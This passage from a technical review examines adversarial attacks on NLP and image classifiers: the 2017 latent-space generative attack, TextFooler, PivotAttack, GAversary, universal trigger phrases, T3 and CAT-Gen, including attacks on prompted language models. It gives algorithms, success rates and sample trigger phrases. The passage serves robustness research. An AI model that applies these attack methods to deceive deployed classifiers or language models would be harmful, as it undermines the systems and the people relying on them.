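It also limits the measurement, because once two classifiers are right all the way to the true boundary for most inputs, they will have the same distance for those inputs, and the average can no longer distinguish them well.

### Distances that are too long

Some mistakes make the distance longer. A classifier that answers "neutral" to everything has an infinite distance, though it would be right on only about a third of SNLI pairs. Less extreme cases are more worrying. If a classifier can't tell an electric guitar from an acoustic one, the search will cross a true boundary without changing the classifier's answer, which raises its average distance. Without labels, nobody can tell this kind of stability from accuracy.

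Theory gives a ceiling for the distance. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that the latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution. If a classifier assigns a share $p_i$ of the generated data to class $i$, the share of inputs with a latent distance of at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$P(\Delta z \leq \eta) \;\geq\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\Phi(a_i + \eta) - \Phi(a_i)\right], \qquad a_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

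This holds for any classifier, including a perfect one. With two classes, a classifier reaches the ceiling if its boundary in the latent space is flat. So if the true boundary is curved, a classifier with a flat boundary can have a larger average distance than a perfect classifier.

If the inverter's vectors are distributed like the generator's random inputs, as its training encourages, the formula implies that the shortest distances average at most about 0.47 for ten equally common digits. Zhao and colleagues report 1.24 and 1.61, roughly three times that limit, probably because random sampling tends to miss the nearest adversary.

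The ranking could still hold despite this. A random search stops roughly where changed answers become common enough for one of its samples to hit one, so the distance it finds depends on how common they are near the input as well as how close the nearest one is. That may even improve the ranking, because accuracy also depends on how common mistakes are. The shortest distance alone can mislead. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) illustrates this with points that are equally far from a boundary but face different risks because the boundary has a different shape around each.

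### Mistakes on realistic images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the link between accuracy and latent attacks more directly. They worked with the data manifold, the set of images that could really occur, which corresponds to the winding curve in the 2017 paper's toy example. They trained five image classifiers for each training size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked them in two ways.

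One attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other encoded an image as a latent vector, used the classifier's gradient to change each number in the vector by up to 0.3, and decoded the result. This kept the altered image on the manifold, or a model's approximation of it. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class. They altered a 5 with a model trained only on 5s, so the result should still be a 5.

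As test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. The relationship was close for handwritten characters and for artificial letters, where the researchers knew the manifold exactly. It was looser for pictures of clothing, and the researchers thought this was because the generated images weren't close enough to real errors. Under ordinary training, the pixel attack's success rate barely depended on test error.

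Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors, meaning realistic inputs that the classifier gets wrong, of the kind a large enough test set would contain. This is good support for the reasoning behind the 2017 claim, but not for the label-free version of it, because they needed each image's label to pick the right generative model. Their clothing result is also a reason for caution with text, since ARAE's sentences are often poor imitations of real ones.

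### Accuracy is not robustness

Zhao and colleagues say that their distances measure robustness, and they use accuracy to check this. The two can come apart. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, measured both for five networks on each of three image tasks. Like Stutz and colleagues, they used gradients and a separate generative model for each class. These are their results for classifying photographs of faces as male or female, with distances scaled for the number of dimensions:

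| Training | Accuracy | Average latent distance | Average pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0972 | 0.0041 |
| With noisy images | 96.8% | 0.0957 | 0.0143 |
| With conventional augmentation | 96.5% | 0.0914 | 0.0033 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 95.0% | 0.0801 | 0.0037 |
| With augmentation and noise | 94.7% | 0.0828 | 0.0135 |

Latent distance ranks the networks in the same order as accuracy, except for the last two, whose accuracies differ by 0.3 points. But it is a poor basis for choosing a classifier to resist pixel attacks. The network trained with augmentation and noise withstood pixel changes more than three times as large as the most accurate network did, yet its latent distance was shorter.

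The results for telling bedrooms from churches were similar, with only the two least accurate networks out of order. For digits, four of the networks had accuracies between 98.3% and 99.2%. Latent distance, however, ranked these four in exactly the reverse order of accuracy in one of the two settings that Buzhinsky and colleagues tried, and in nearly the reverse order in the other. The 80 classifiers in the 2017 paper also identified digits, so the strong correlation there is probably due in large part to their wider range of accuracies.

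### One generator at a time

A latent distance is meaningful only relative to the generator and inverter that produced it. The random forest for digits and the TreeLSTM for entailment have almost the same accuracy, about 90%, but their average distances are 1.24 and 0.26. No formula converts a distance into an accuracy, so the method can only rank classifiers that share a task, a generator, an inverter and the search settings. For text, the only evidence comes from three classifiers on one dataset.

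Labeling the same 1,260 sentence pairs would instead give each classifier's accuracy to within about three percentage points, with one query per pair. At six rounds of 100 samples per sentence, the hybrid search would take about 750,000 queries per classifier and yield only a ranking. The search makes sense only where queries are nearly free and labels are very expensive.

### Estimating accuracy without labels today

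Recent methods use other signals. Some start from the classifier's average confidence, which they must first correct because raw confidence is usually too high (*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, 2026). Others use older labelled data and give more weight to the examples that resemble the new data (*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). Confidence can't reveal the errors a model makes with high confidence, so Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measures how low a probability a second language model assigns to the first one's answer.

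*CoEval* (2026) comes closest to the 2017 aim of ranking models. It uses a panel of language models as judges, and its ranking of thirteen models had a correlation of 0.95 with their true order. Ranking is still harder when accuracies are close. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained or prompted a second model to predict a text classifier's errors, then used the predictions to rank locations or product categories by how well the classifier would do on them. The best predictor's average rank correlation was 0.635 for tweets from fifteen US locations, but 0.392 for fifteen categories of Amazon reviews, where accuracies clustered tightly around 70%.

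## How does the method compare with attacks that replace words?

Zhao and colleagues generated whole sentences because they thought editing existing ones would damage the text. Most later attacks on text classifiers do edit existing text, usually by replacing a few words with synonyms. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented a typical one, TextFooler, as a simple baseline in *Is BERT Really Robust?*

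### How TextFooler works

TextFooler begins by measuring how much each word contributes to the classifier's answer. Write $F_Y(X)$ for the classifier's confidence that the text $X$ belongs to its correct class $Y$, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ for the text with its $i$th word deleted. The importance of that word is

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If deleting "great" from a film review lowers the confidence in "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60, for example, the importance of "great" is 0.35. When a deletion changes the classifier's answer, the formula also adds the rise in confidence in the new class. The attack then proceeds as follows:

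1. Take the most important word, skipping common ones such as "the".
2. Look up its 50 closest synonyms in a set of word vectors designed for the purpose. Drop any that are too distant or are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining synonym into the text. Drop those that change the text's overall meaning too much, as measured by a sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector.
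4. Run the classifier on the rest. If any of them changes the answer, return the one closest in meaning to the original.
5. Otherwise, keep the synonym that lowers the confidence in the correct class the most, and repeat with the next word.

One SNLI hypothesis, "The child is at the beach", became "The youngster is at the shore". That was enough to fool BERT.

TextFooler is a black-box attack, but it needs the model's confidence scores, not just its labels, to rank words and choose synonyms. Much of its effect comes from the ranking. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0%, but accuracy fell only to 59.2% when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words, chosen at random. The 2017 method has no such ranking to guide its search.

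TextFooler also needs far fewer queries. It used an average of 60 per SNLI example against BERT, while the simple 2017 search would need roughly 1,200 to 2,600 at the distances reported for text. TextFooler has little to search because a short hypothesis contains few words worth replacing.

Replacing words did less damage to grammar than Zhao and colleagues had feared. Two native speakers rated TextFooler's SNLI sentences at 4.27 out of 5 for grammar, compared with 4.50 for the originals. They also rated the altered sentences' similarity to the originals at 0.86 on average, counting "ambiguous" as half a point. In the 2017 pilot, average similarity was 0.58 for sentences that fooled the TreeLSTM. The two studies scored similarity differently, so the comparison is rough.

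TextFooler's results also offer some support for the idea that fooling better classifiers takes larger changes. On four of five text classification datasets, TextFooler had to replace a larger share of words the more accurate the classifier was. For short film reviews, it replaced 14.3%, 14.9% and 16.7% of words for classifiers with accuracies of 78.0%, 80.7% and 86.0%. But each dataset was tested with the same three kinds of classifier, so the datasets don't provide independent tests.

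### The OpenAttack comparison

Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) compared the 2017 method with fourteen other attacks in the paper that introduced the *OpenAttack* toolkit. Their target was a BERT classifier with 90.31% accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They ran each attack with its default settings on 1,000 sentences that BERT had classified correctly, allowing at most 500 queries per sentence.

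Two of the other attacks also rewrite whole sentences. SEA applies paraphrasing rules, and SCPN uses a neural network to paraphrase a sentence into a different grammatical structure. These are the results for all three, with TextFooler for comparison:

| Attack | Success rate | Similarity | Perplexity | Grammatical errors | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 12% | 0.90 | 398 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
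| SCPN | 68% | 0.56 | 432 | 2.7 | 11.0 |
| 2017 method | 41% | 0.26 | 512 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| TextFooler | 90% | 0.87 | 621 | 4.6 | 130.5 |

The success rate is the share of sentences for which the attack changed BERT's answer. Similarity compares the original and altered sentences using a sentence encoder, and higher values mean the two are closer. Perplexity measures how poorly the language model GPT-2 predicts the altered sentence, so lower values suggest more fluent text. An automatic grammar checker counted the errors. The last column is the average number of queries to BERT.

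Text from the 2017 method had lower perplexity than text from TextFooler or any of the five other attacks that replace words using confidence scores. This fits the claim that a generator produces more fluent text than word replacement does. But text from both paraphrasing attacks had even lower perplexity and fewer grammatical errors.

Perplexity is also a poor guide to fluency here. The VIPER attack, which swaps letters for similar-looking ones, scored 347 despite averaging 15.8 grammatical errors. Zeng and colleagues give no perplexity for the unaltered reviews, so it is hard to say what a good score would be.

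The method's weakest result was its similarity to the original text, at 0.26, which means that the rewritten review often had little to do with the one it came from. Only VIPER scored lower, at 0.22, but a person can usually still read the original despite VIPER's odd letters.

The 41% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because if half the reviews are positive, replacing each review with another at random would change the classifier's answer about half the time. Zeng and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that keeps its correct label, but they don't report having people check this. Some of the successful attacks probably changed the review's actual sentiment.

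### What Zeng and colleagues tested

The average of two queries fits the default setting in OpenAttack's source code, which queries the classifier once, with a single noisy reconstruction of the review. The other query is probably for the original review's label. The figure can't come from the published search, which makes 100 queries in its first round alone, or from the toolkit's separate version for SNLI, which makes at least ten.

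By default, the program loads the generator and the inverter but never uses them, so the review goes straight from the encoder to the decoder. The code also deletes words outside the model's vocabulary and drops everything after the first full stop. These steps could damage a review's meaning and grammar however good the networks are.

The comparison therefore measures how often one noisy reconstruction of a review changes BERT's prediction. It doesn't test the latent search, which is the central idea of the 2017 paper.

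Zeng and colleagues write that they confirmed their implementations by comparing their results with the originally reported ones. For this attack there were no suitable original results, because Zhao and colleagues reported no success rate for text and didn't test film reviews.

A full search would probably have a higher success rate, because it would try many sentences instead of one, but the sentences it found might be no closer to the original review. If the encoder and decoder already lose most of a review's meaning, a search that relies on them starts far from the original. The result is therefore weak evidence about the attack but a reasonable warning about using this kind of autoencoder on film reviews.

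Even a faithful version of the method would have had trouble finding adversarial examples within the comparison's limit of 500 queries. At 100 queries a round, the simple search could run only five rounds and reach a latent distance of 0.05, less than half the shortest average reported for SNLI. Distances for film reviews would depend on the generator, but five rounds is very few.

### A success rate of 69.6%

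Maheshwary and colleagues give a different success rate for the 2017 method, 69.6% on SNLI, but this figure is probably a copying error. It appears in their table of attacks on InferSent, an entailment classifier, where their own attack scores 96.6%.

Zhao and colleagues didn't attack InferSent. The number 69.60% appears in their paper as the test accuracy of their LSTM classifier on SNLI, and someone looking for a result to cite could easily have copied it from the wrong column.

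Other numbers in the same table also seem to come from earlier papers. The success rates and percentages of words changed for two attacks, TextBugger and the genetic attack, exactly match those in Jin and colleagues' paper. But that paper's comparison doesn't include the 2017 method, so the 69.6% can't be a success rate taken from it.

The 69.6% could also have come from another accuracy, which Jin and colleagues report for InferSent on one part of MultiNLI, a more varied entailment dataset. Maheshwary and colleagues repeat that accuracy elsewhere in their own paper.

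Maheshwary and colleagues don't describe running the method themselves, though they may have done so and happened to get 69.6%. They leave the share of words changed blank and don't mention a limit on the search, without which a success rate would mean little. Unless they publish the details, the figure shouldn't count as evidence about the method.

Maheshwary and colleagues also object that generative adversarial networks are "very hard to train" and that the method needs access to training data. The first objection is fair, because ARAE's results depend heavily on its settings. The second is only partly right, because the text can be unlabelled and needn't be the classifier's training data. In the original experiments, the generator and the classifiers were both trained on SNLI, so nobody has shown how well the attack works with text from elsewhere. A synonym attack avoids this problem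 because it can use the same word vectors for any English text.

Maheshwary and colleagues' attack, which replaces words using only the model's predicted labels, changed BERT's prediction for 94.8% of SNLI examples. They say they were the first to study such hard-label attacks on text, though they also list the 2017 method as an earlier one.

### Why one toolkit includes it and another doesn't

OpenAttack's main rival is TextAttack, a widely used toolkit that leaves the 2017 method out. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, divide every attack into four parts:

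- a goal, such as changing the classifier's answer
- a transformation, which produces altered versions of a text
- constraints, which reject unsuitable versions
- a search method, which decides what to try next

Describing an attack as adding, deleting or replacing words or characters makes it easy to combine the synonyms from one attack with the search method from another.

Zeng and colleagues say that this framework doesn't suit attacks on whole sentences, and that TextAttack therefore has none. A generator produces a complete sentence at once, so a search method has no separate edits to combine. A constraint on the share of words changed would also reject many of the generator's sentences.

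A programmer could still fit the 2017 method into the toolkit by treating "decode some nearby vectors" as a transformation and "widen the radius" as a search method, but little of the toolkit's existing code would be useful. OpenAttack gives each attack more freedom in its structure, which allowed Zeng and colleagues to include SEA, SCPN and the 2017 method.

TextAttack's developers wrote in *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* that all current attacks on text substitute words or characters, and that they hoped to see full-sentence paraphrases in future. The 2017 method and both paraphrasing attacks already existed. The attacks that TextAttack now lists still work on words or characters. TextAttack also offers back-translation, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back, but only to produce extra training data.

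### Word-replacement attacks in 2026

Recent hard-label attacks use far fewer queries than the 2017 search. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) allows 100 queries per text, enough for only one round of the 2017 search.

PivotAttack looks for a small set of words that holds the classifier's answer in place. Write $S$ for a set of words in the text $x$, and $z$ for a version of $x$ that keeps those words but randomly masks others. The attack estimates

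$$p_S = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(f(x) = f(z)\right)\right]$$

Let $p_S$ be the share of masked versions that get the same label as the original when the words in $S$ are kept. If $p_S$ is close to 1, the words in $S$ are enough to support that label almost regardless of the other words. In a review that mentions "one great character interaction", $S$ contains "great" and "character". The attack adds one word at a time to $S$ until $p_S$ is high enough, using most of its queries on the candidate sets that are hardest to tell apart. It then replaces the words in $S$ with synonyms. The attack needs only the model's labels.

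Success rates for hard-label attacks are hard to interpret without the number of queries. With a limit of 100 queries, PivotAttack changed BERT's answer for 30.6% of SST-2 sentences and 25.8% of SNLI examples. The next best attack on SNLI reached 25.5%, and the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues reached 23.6%, compared with the 94.8% they had reported without a limit.

Success rates mean little without a measure of how close the altered text is to the original. OpenAttack's version of the 2017 method had a 41% success rate on SST-2 with two queries, compared with PivotAttack's 30.6% with 100. But PivotAttack changed only 6.4% of the words, while the 2017 method often produced an unrelated review.

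Liang and colleagues also attacked language models prompted to classify text. PivotAttack succeeded on 52.6% of SST-2 sentences against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and 54.6% against Gemma 3. Training the Qwen model on the task lowered the rate to 29.6%.

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, present GAversary, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and mutates the most promising ones. It uses the classifier's raw scores, so it is a black-box attack but not a hard-label one. On short film reviews from a dataset called MR, it cut BERT's accuracy from 84.24% to 19.51%. This means that it succeeded on about 77% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. A similar calculation for TextFooler gives 87% on the same dataset:

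| Attack | What it uses | Success rate against BERT | Queries per review | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Confidence scores | 87% | 166 | 16.7% |
| PivotAttack | Labels only | 47.5% | At most 100 | 5.9% |
| GAversary | Raw scores | 77% | 133 | 20.7% |

The three teams used different copies of BERT and different rules for acceptable changes, so small gaps in the table aren't meaningful. Still, GAversary doesn't seem to improve much on TextFooler, which is seven years older. GAversary used somewhat fewer queries but changed more words, even though it has no rule about parts of speech or overall meaning. Singh and colleagues compared it only with the attacks BAE and A2T, and it reduced accuracy more than either.

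Neither 2026 paper tests the 2017 method. The seven attacks Liang and colleagues chose for comparison are all hard-label attacks that replace words. Singh and colleagues cite the 2017 paper and suggest that their kind of search could be faster than a generative adversarial network, but they built GAversary in TextAttack, which doesn't include the 2017 method.

Zhao and colleagues generated sentences to avoid unnatural text, which some attacks that replace words still produce. In one successful attack, GAversary changed a review's description of emotions cascading "over the screen" to "over per screen". Singh and colleagues found the same mistake several times.

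## What did later work keep and what did it replace?

Some later work went back to replacing words, but other researchers kept the 2017 design, in which a program encodes an input as a vector, moves the vector and decodes the result. They changed how the program decides where to move the vector, which model generates the text, or how the method keeps the new text close to the original.

### Following the gradient instead of guessing

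Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, criticize two features of the 2017 method. Its latent vectors have to follow a normal distribution, which they consider too simple to capture what sentences mean. Its search is also slow, because it tries random vectors and starts over for every sentence.

One later method trains the attack together with the generative model. One encoder maps a sentence to a vector, a second encoder maps it to a slightly different vector, and a decoder turns the second vector into the adversarial sentence. Training pushes the new sentence to stay close to the original while changing the classifier's answer. After training, the networks produce a sentence in one pass, with no search.

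To avoid the normal distribution, Dia and colleagues worked with five versions of each encoder at a time. They used Stein variational gradient descent, which moves all five towards settings that fit the data well and pushes them apart so that they don't become identical. They also computed a set of perpendicular directions from the vectors of a batch of real sentences, and trained the second encoder to take small steps only along those directions. This should waste less effort than random sampling, because random samples in 100 dimensions mostly go in directions that don't matter.

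The drawback is that training needs the classifier's gradient, which makes the attack white-box. It couldn't have probed Google Translate.

They tested the text version on SNLI, with the same limit of ten words per sentence, against a classifier with 89.42% accuracy. People judged 20 of the resulting sentences, and 20 that the 2017 method had produced against the TreeLSTM:

| Question | Dia and colleagues | 2017 method |
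|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence semantically sound? | 83.7% | 79.6% |
| Is it similar to the original? | 60.4% | 56.3% |

A four-point gap on 20 hand-picked sentences is too small to show an improvement. The figures for the 2017 method are still useful because they nearly match those from the original pilot study.

Dia and colleagues counted an adversarial example as a success only if a person confirmed that the correct label hadn't changed, but they gave no success rate for text. In some of their examples, the classifier is clearly wrong. One premise describes a man waterskiing while attached to a parachute. When the hypothesis changed from "A bulldozer knocks down a house" to "A bulldozer knocks down a cage", the classifier's answer changed from contradiction to entailment.

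Zhao, Dua and Singh also printed nine failures, which few papers do. In one, the premise is "A skier", and the hypothesis "Someone is skiing" became "Man is skiing". The classifier correctly switched to neutral, since the skier may be a woman. Another of the nine looks like a real mistake by the classifier. The premise describes three youngsters shovelling snow, but the classifier answered neutral for "Kids working to clear snow". Its place on the list suggests that even the people running an experiment can find entailment labels hard to judge.

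The decoder remained the weak point in later work. Researchers who tried ARAE's decoder found that a convolutional network produced more readable text, though it sometimes changed the meaning. Small changes to the latent vector often left the sentence unchanged, and large ones produced nonsense. They thought a better sentence generator trained on far more text, such as GPT, would fix this.

### One phrase for many inputs

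Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) also cite the 2017 paper in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. They kept ARAE, but instead of starting from a sentence, they looked for a trigger, a short phrase that misleads a classifier when placed in front of any input. Eric Wallace and colleagues, including 2017 co-author Sameer Singh, had found triggers in 2019 by using gradients to pick words, but these were nonsensical strings such as "zoning tapping fiennes".

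The new search starts from a random noise vector $n_0$, which ARAE's generator and decoder turn into a phrase. It then repeats the step

$$n_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left[\,n_k + \eta \, \nabla_{n_k} \mathcal{L}\big(F([t_k; x]),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $t_k$ is the phrase decoded from $n_k$, $[t_k; x]$ is that phrase followed by an input $x$ with correct label $y$, $F$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss. Each update moves $n_k$ by a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss over a set of inputs. If the result is more than $\epsilon$ from $n_0$, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back within that distance, because the generator produces poor text when its input is unlike the noise used in training.

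Song and colleagues used a variant of the Gumbel-softmax trick to get a gradient through the decoder's choice of words. The trick treats the random choice as smooth when computing the gradient. They ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting vectors, then picked the phrase that best balanced reducing the classifier's accuracy with fluency under GPT-2.

| Inputs | Phrase placed in front | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
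|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | the accident forced the empty windows shut down | 89.0% | 27.0% |
| Negative film reviews | will deliver a deeply affected children from parents | 82.6% | 8.6% |
| Entailed hypotheses | some black women taking the photo last month | 89.8% | 0% |
| Neutral hypotheses | the man drowned in hospital and died in | 86.5% | 3.3% |
| Contradicted hypotheses | they are helping for training achievement for a | 79.8% | 26.8% |

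The film-review results are reasonable evidence of a weakness, because the researchers barred a list of sentiment words from the phrases, although the list evidently didn't include "accident". The fall to 0% for entailment is much weaker evidence. A premise about dogs in a field entails that there are animals outdoors, but it doesn't entail anything about women taking a photo last month, so a classifier is right to stop answering "entailment" when someone adds that phrase to the hypothesis. The result for contradicted hypotheses is more convincing, since a false statement stays false when someone adds another claim to it.

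Raters compared the naturalness of the new phrases with that of phrases from the 2019 method, and 78% of their judgements favoured the new ones. When raters saw a phrase with a real input, they called the text natural 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for unaltered text, but they weren't asked about labels.

Phrases made for an LSTM also worked on BERT, which the search had never used. They cut its accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones. An attacker without access to a model's gradient could therefore use their own model to find phrases that fool it.

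### A decoder that follows the grammar

In *T3*, Boxin Wang and colleagues (2019) object that the 2017 method gives no explicit control over the quality of its sentences. They built an autoencoder that follows a sentence's grammar. A parser first arranges the words in a tree, with each word attached to the one it depends on. The encoder combines the words from the leaves up to the root, and the decoder works back down the same tree, so the new sentence keeps roughly the same structure.

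The attack can change either the vector at the root, which represents the whole sentence, or the separate vectors of the words. In both cases, it looks for a small change $\delta$ to the original vector $z$ by solving

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\| + c \, h(z + \delta)$$

The function $h$ falls as the classifier gets closer to the wrong answer the attacker chose, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The aim is much the same as in 2017, to change the classifier's answer with the shortest possible move, but the search now follows a gradient.

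Like Jia and Liang, Boxin Wang and colleagues left the original text unchanged and added the new sentence. In one example, a paragraph says that Jonathan Powell suspended a television series in 1989. After they added "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", a model answered that Trump had ended the series. To avoid contradicting the paragraph, they rejected any added sentence that shared a word with the sentence containing the answer.

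They also attacked classifiers that predict a Yelp review's star rating, aiming for five stars on bad reviews and one star on good ones. Changing the word vectors succeeded on 99.0% of reviews against BERT. Seq2Sick, an older gradient attack that has no tree, succeeded on 97.4%, so the autoencoder added little when the attacker had full access to the classifier. It helped more when the sentences had to fool a model other than the one used to make them. The success rate against BERT was then 49.9%, compared with 21.8% for Seq2Sick.

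Moving only the root vector is closer to what Zhao and colleagues did. The root-only attack was weaker, leaving BERT with 36.3% accuracy rather than 0.7%, but people preferred its sentences about two times in three.

The best evidence that the choice of autoencoder matters comes from a comparison on question answering. The target was a model called BiDAF, which had an F1 score of 70.6 on unaltered paragraphs:

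| Autoencoder | What the attack moves | BiDAF's F1 score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | Sentence code | 57.5 |
| Tree | Root vector | 34.0 |
| Tree | Word vectors | 17.6 |

All three cases used the same search, so a better text model turned a weak attack into a strong one. But the tree decoder also receives the original sentence's tree, information that the LSTM doesn't get.

People also did worse on the altered texts. Their accuracy on review sentiment fell from 95% to 82%, and their F1 score on questions from 91.0 to about 82. Boxin Wang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to how they broke ties between raters. Settling ties in favour of the correct answer raised one of the question-answering scores from 82.9 to 89.2. Tie-breaking explains the drop on questions better than the 13-point drop on reviews, which suggests that some of the added sentences made the opinion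 unclear.

### Choosing the class before generating

A generator that takes a class as well as a random vector offers another way to keep the correct answer fixed. Yang Song, Rui Shu and colleagues built one for images in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Their attack has no original image. It asks the generator $g$ for an image of class $y_s$, such as a 5, and searches for a vector $z$ whose image the target classifier $f$ puts in some other class $y_t$. The search uses the classifier's gradient to minimise

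$$-\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\right) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s))$$

The first term rewards the wrong answer. The second penalises any of the $m$ numbers in $z$ that moves more than $\epsilon$ from its value in a random starting vector $z^0$, because the search might otherwise always end at the same image. The third uses another classifier, $c$, to check that the image still looks like a 5.

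*AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image can pass the check by $c$ without looking realistic to a person, so the results need human evaluation. For each of two hardened classifiers, Yang Song and colleagues generated 10,000 images of digits that the classifier got wrong, and five people labelled every image. The majority agreed with the requested class for 86.6% and 88.8% of the images, but for only 48.3% and 57.3% when the requested digit was a 1.

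Both classifiers had a mathematical guarantee that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could fool them on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of images, respectively. This guarantee covers only small changes to existing images, so the generated digits show how limited it is without breaking it.

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, did something similar for text. They don't cite the 2017 paper. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, an autoencoder with random codes and a setting for the desired class. They trained it against a fixed sentiment classifier with the loss

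$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} + \phi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards fooling the classifier. The third comes from a set of discriminators, one for each class, which learn to tell real reviews of that class from generated ones. A "positive" review therefore has to resemble real positive reviews. The weight $\phi$ controls how strongly training pushes the generator to fool the classifier.

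Training the generator took one to three hours and required the classifier's gradient. The generator could then write any number of reviews without querying the classifier again. Rewriting an existing review took 0.014 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for TextBugger, an attack that misspells and replaces words.

To measure the effect of the discriminators, Ren and colleagues removed them and compared the results. They read 100 reviews from each version to see whether people would assign the intended class:

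| Reviews | Discriminators | Fooled the classifier | Valid to a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | No | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDb | Yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDb | No | 94.3% | 12% |

Most of the output from the versions without discriminators is useless, although their success rates are slightly higher. They fool the classifier by putting words like "bad" into reviews that are meant to be positive. Xu and colleagues also got 12% when their autoencoder had nothing to preserve the label.

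This approach suits sentiment classification because a review's label depends only on the review. In textual entailment, the label also depends on the premise, so a generator would need the premise as input to produce a hypothesis with a given label.

### Changing only the product

Tianlu Wang and colleagues cite the 2017 method and built their own attack, CAT-Gen, partly because they found the earlier method's sentences unrelated to the originals. CAT-Gen limits which attribute of the text may change instead of how far the vector may move. The attacker names an attribute that shouldn't affect the label. For the sentiment of Amazon reviews, they used the product category.

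An encoder and decoder first learn to copy reviews, with the category as a separate input. A classifier that recognises categories then trains the decoder to write a review that fits a different one. To attack a review $s$ with category $a$ and sentiment $y$, the program rewrites it for every other category and picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a' \neq a} \left[-\log p(y \mid s_{a'})\right]$$

Here $s_{a'}$ is the review rewritten for category $a'$, and $p$ is the sentiment classifier's confidence in the original label. With ten categories, there are nine versions to try, compared with a hundred samples in one round of the 2017 search.

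Tianlu Wang and colleagues compared CAT-Gen with TextFooler and the genetic attack on reviews of up to 25 tokens. They also collected examples that had all fooled one classifier, then tried them on a retrained copy of that classifier and on a classifier of another type.

| Measure | TextFooler | Genetic attack | CAT-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original (BLEU-4) | 68.9 | 64.3 | 38.8 |
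| Perplexity, model trained on a billion words | 1,854 | 964 | 730 |
| Perplexity, model trained on Wikipedia | 1,805 | 1,189 | 869 |
| Perplexity, model trained on news | 337 | 480 | 359 |
| Accuracy of the retrained classifier | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| Accuracy of an LSTM classifier | 85.6% | 80.5% | 51.5% |

The CAT-Gen paper treats low overlap with the original text as a sign of diversity, though it also means that less of the original survives. CAT-Gen's text scored as the most fluent under two of the three language models, and TextFooler's scored slightly better under the third.

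Retraining the classifier fixed about 85% of its errors on TextFooler's examples but only half of its errors on CAT-Gen's. This suggests that most of the TextFooler errors depended on chance in one training run, and Tianlu Wang and colleagues conclude that CAT-Gen, their attack, finds deeper weaknesses. But a retrained classifier would also be marked wrong again on any review whose sentiment really had changed. Nobody checked how many of CAT-Gen's reviews kept their sentiment, and the one about a product "covered in good directions" is probably not the only one that didn't.

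The same doubt applies to the attempt to repair the classifier. Adding CAT-Gen's examples to the training data raised accuracy on new CAT-Gen examples from 49.3% to 92.5%, but accuracy on TextFooler's examples stayed at about 84%. The classifier may have learned to ignore the product category, or may have learned the wrong labels that come with these rewrites. Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly, from 91.9% to 92.4%, so any wrong labels did no visible harm there.

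### SPARTA and a much better autoencoder

All these text attacks used small generative models that produce poor English by current standards. Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) combined latent search with a large pretrained autoencoder in *SPARTA*. They don't cite the 2017 paper, but their attack also encodes a sentence, samples nearby vectors, decodes them and queries a black box.

Their targets are reasoning segmentation models, not text classifiers. These models receive an image and a query such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?" and mark the pixels that answer it. The score for an answer is its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the marked region and the correct one, divided by the total area they cover together. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. A good paraphrase of the query should leave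 the IoU about the same.

The autoencoder, SONAR, comes from a model for machine translation and has about a billion parameters. It compresses a sentence into 768 numbers. It was trained to translate, to reconstruct intact and damaged sentences, and to place translations of the same sentence close together. Unlike ARAE's training, learning to translate encourages the encoder to place sentences by meaning, because two sentences that mean the same thing often have the same translation.

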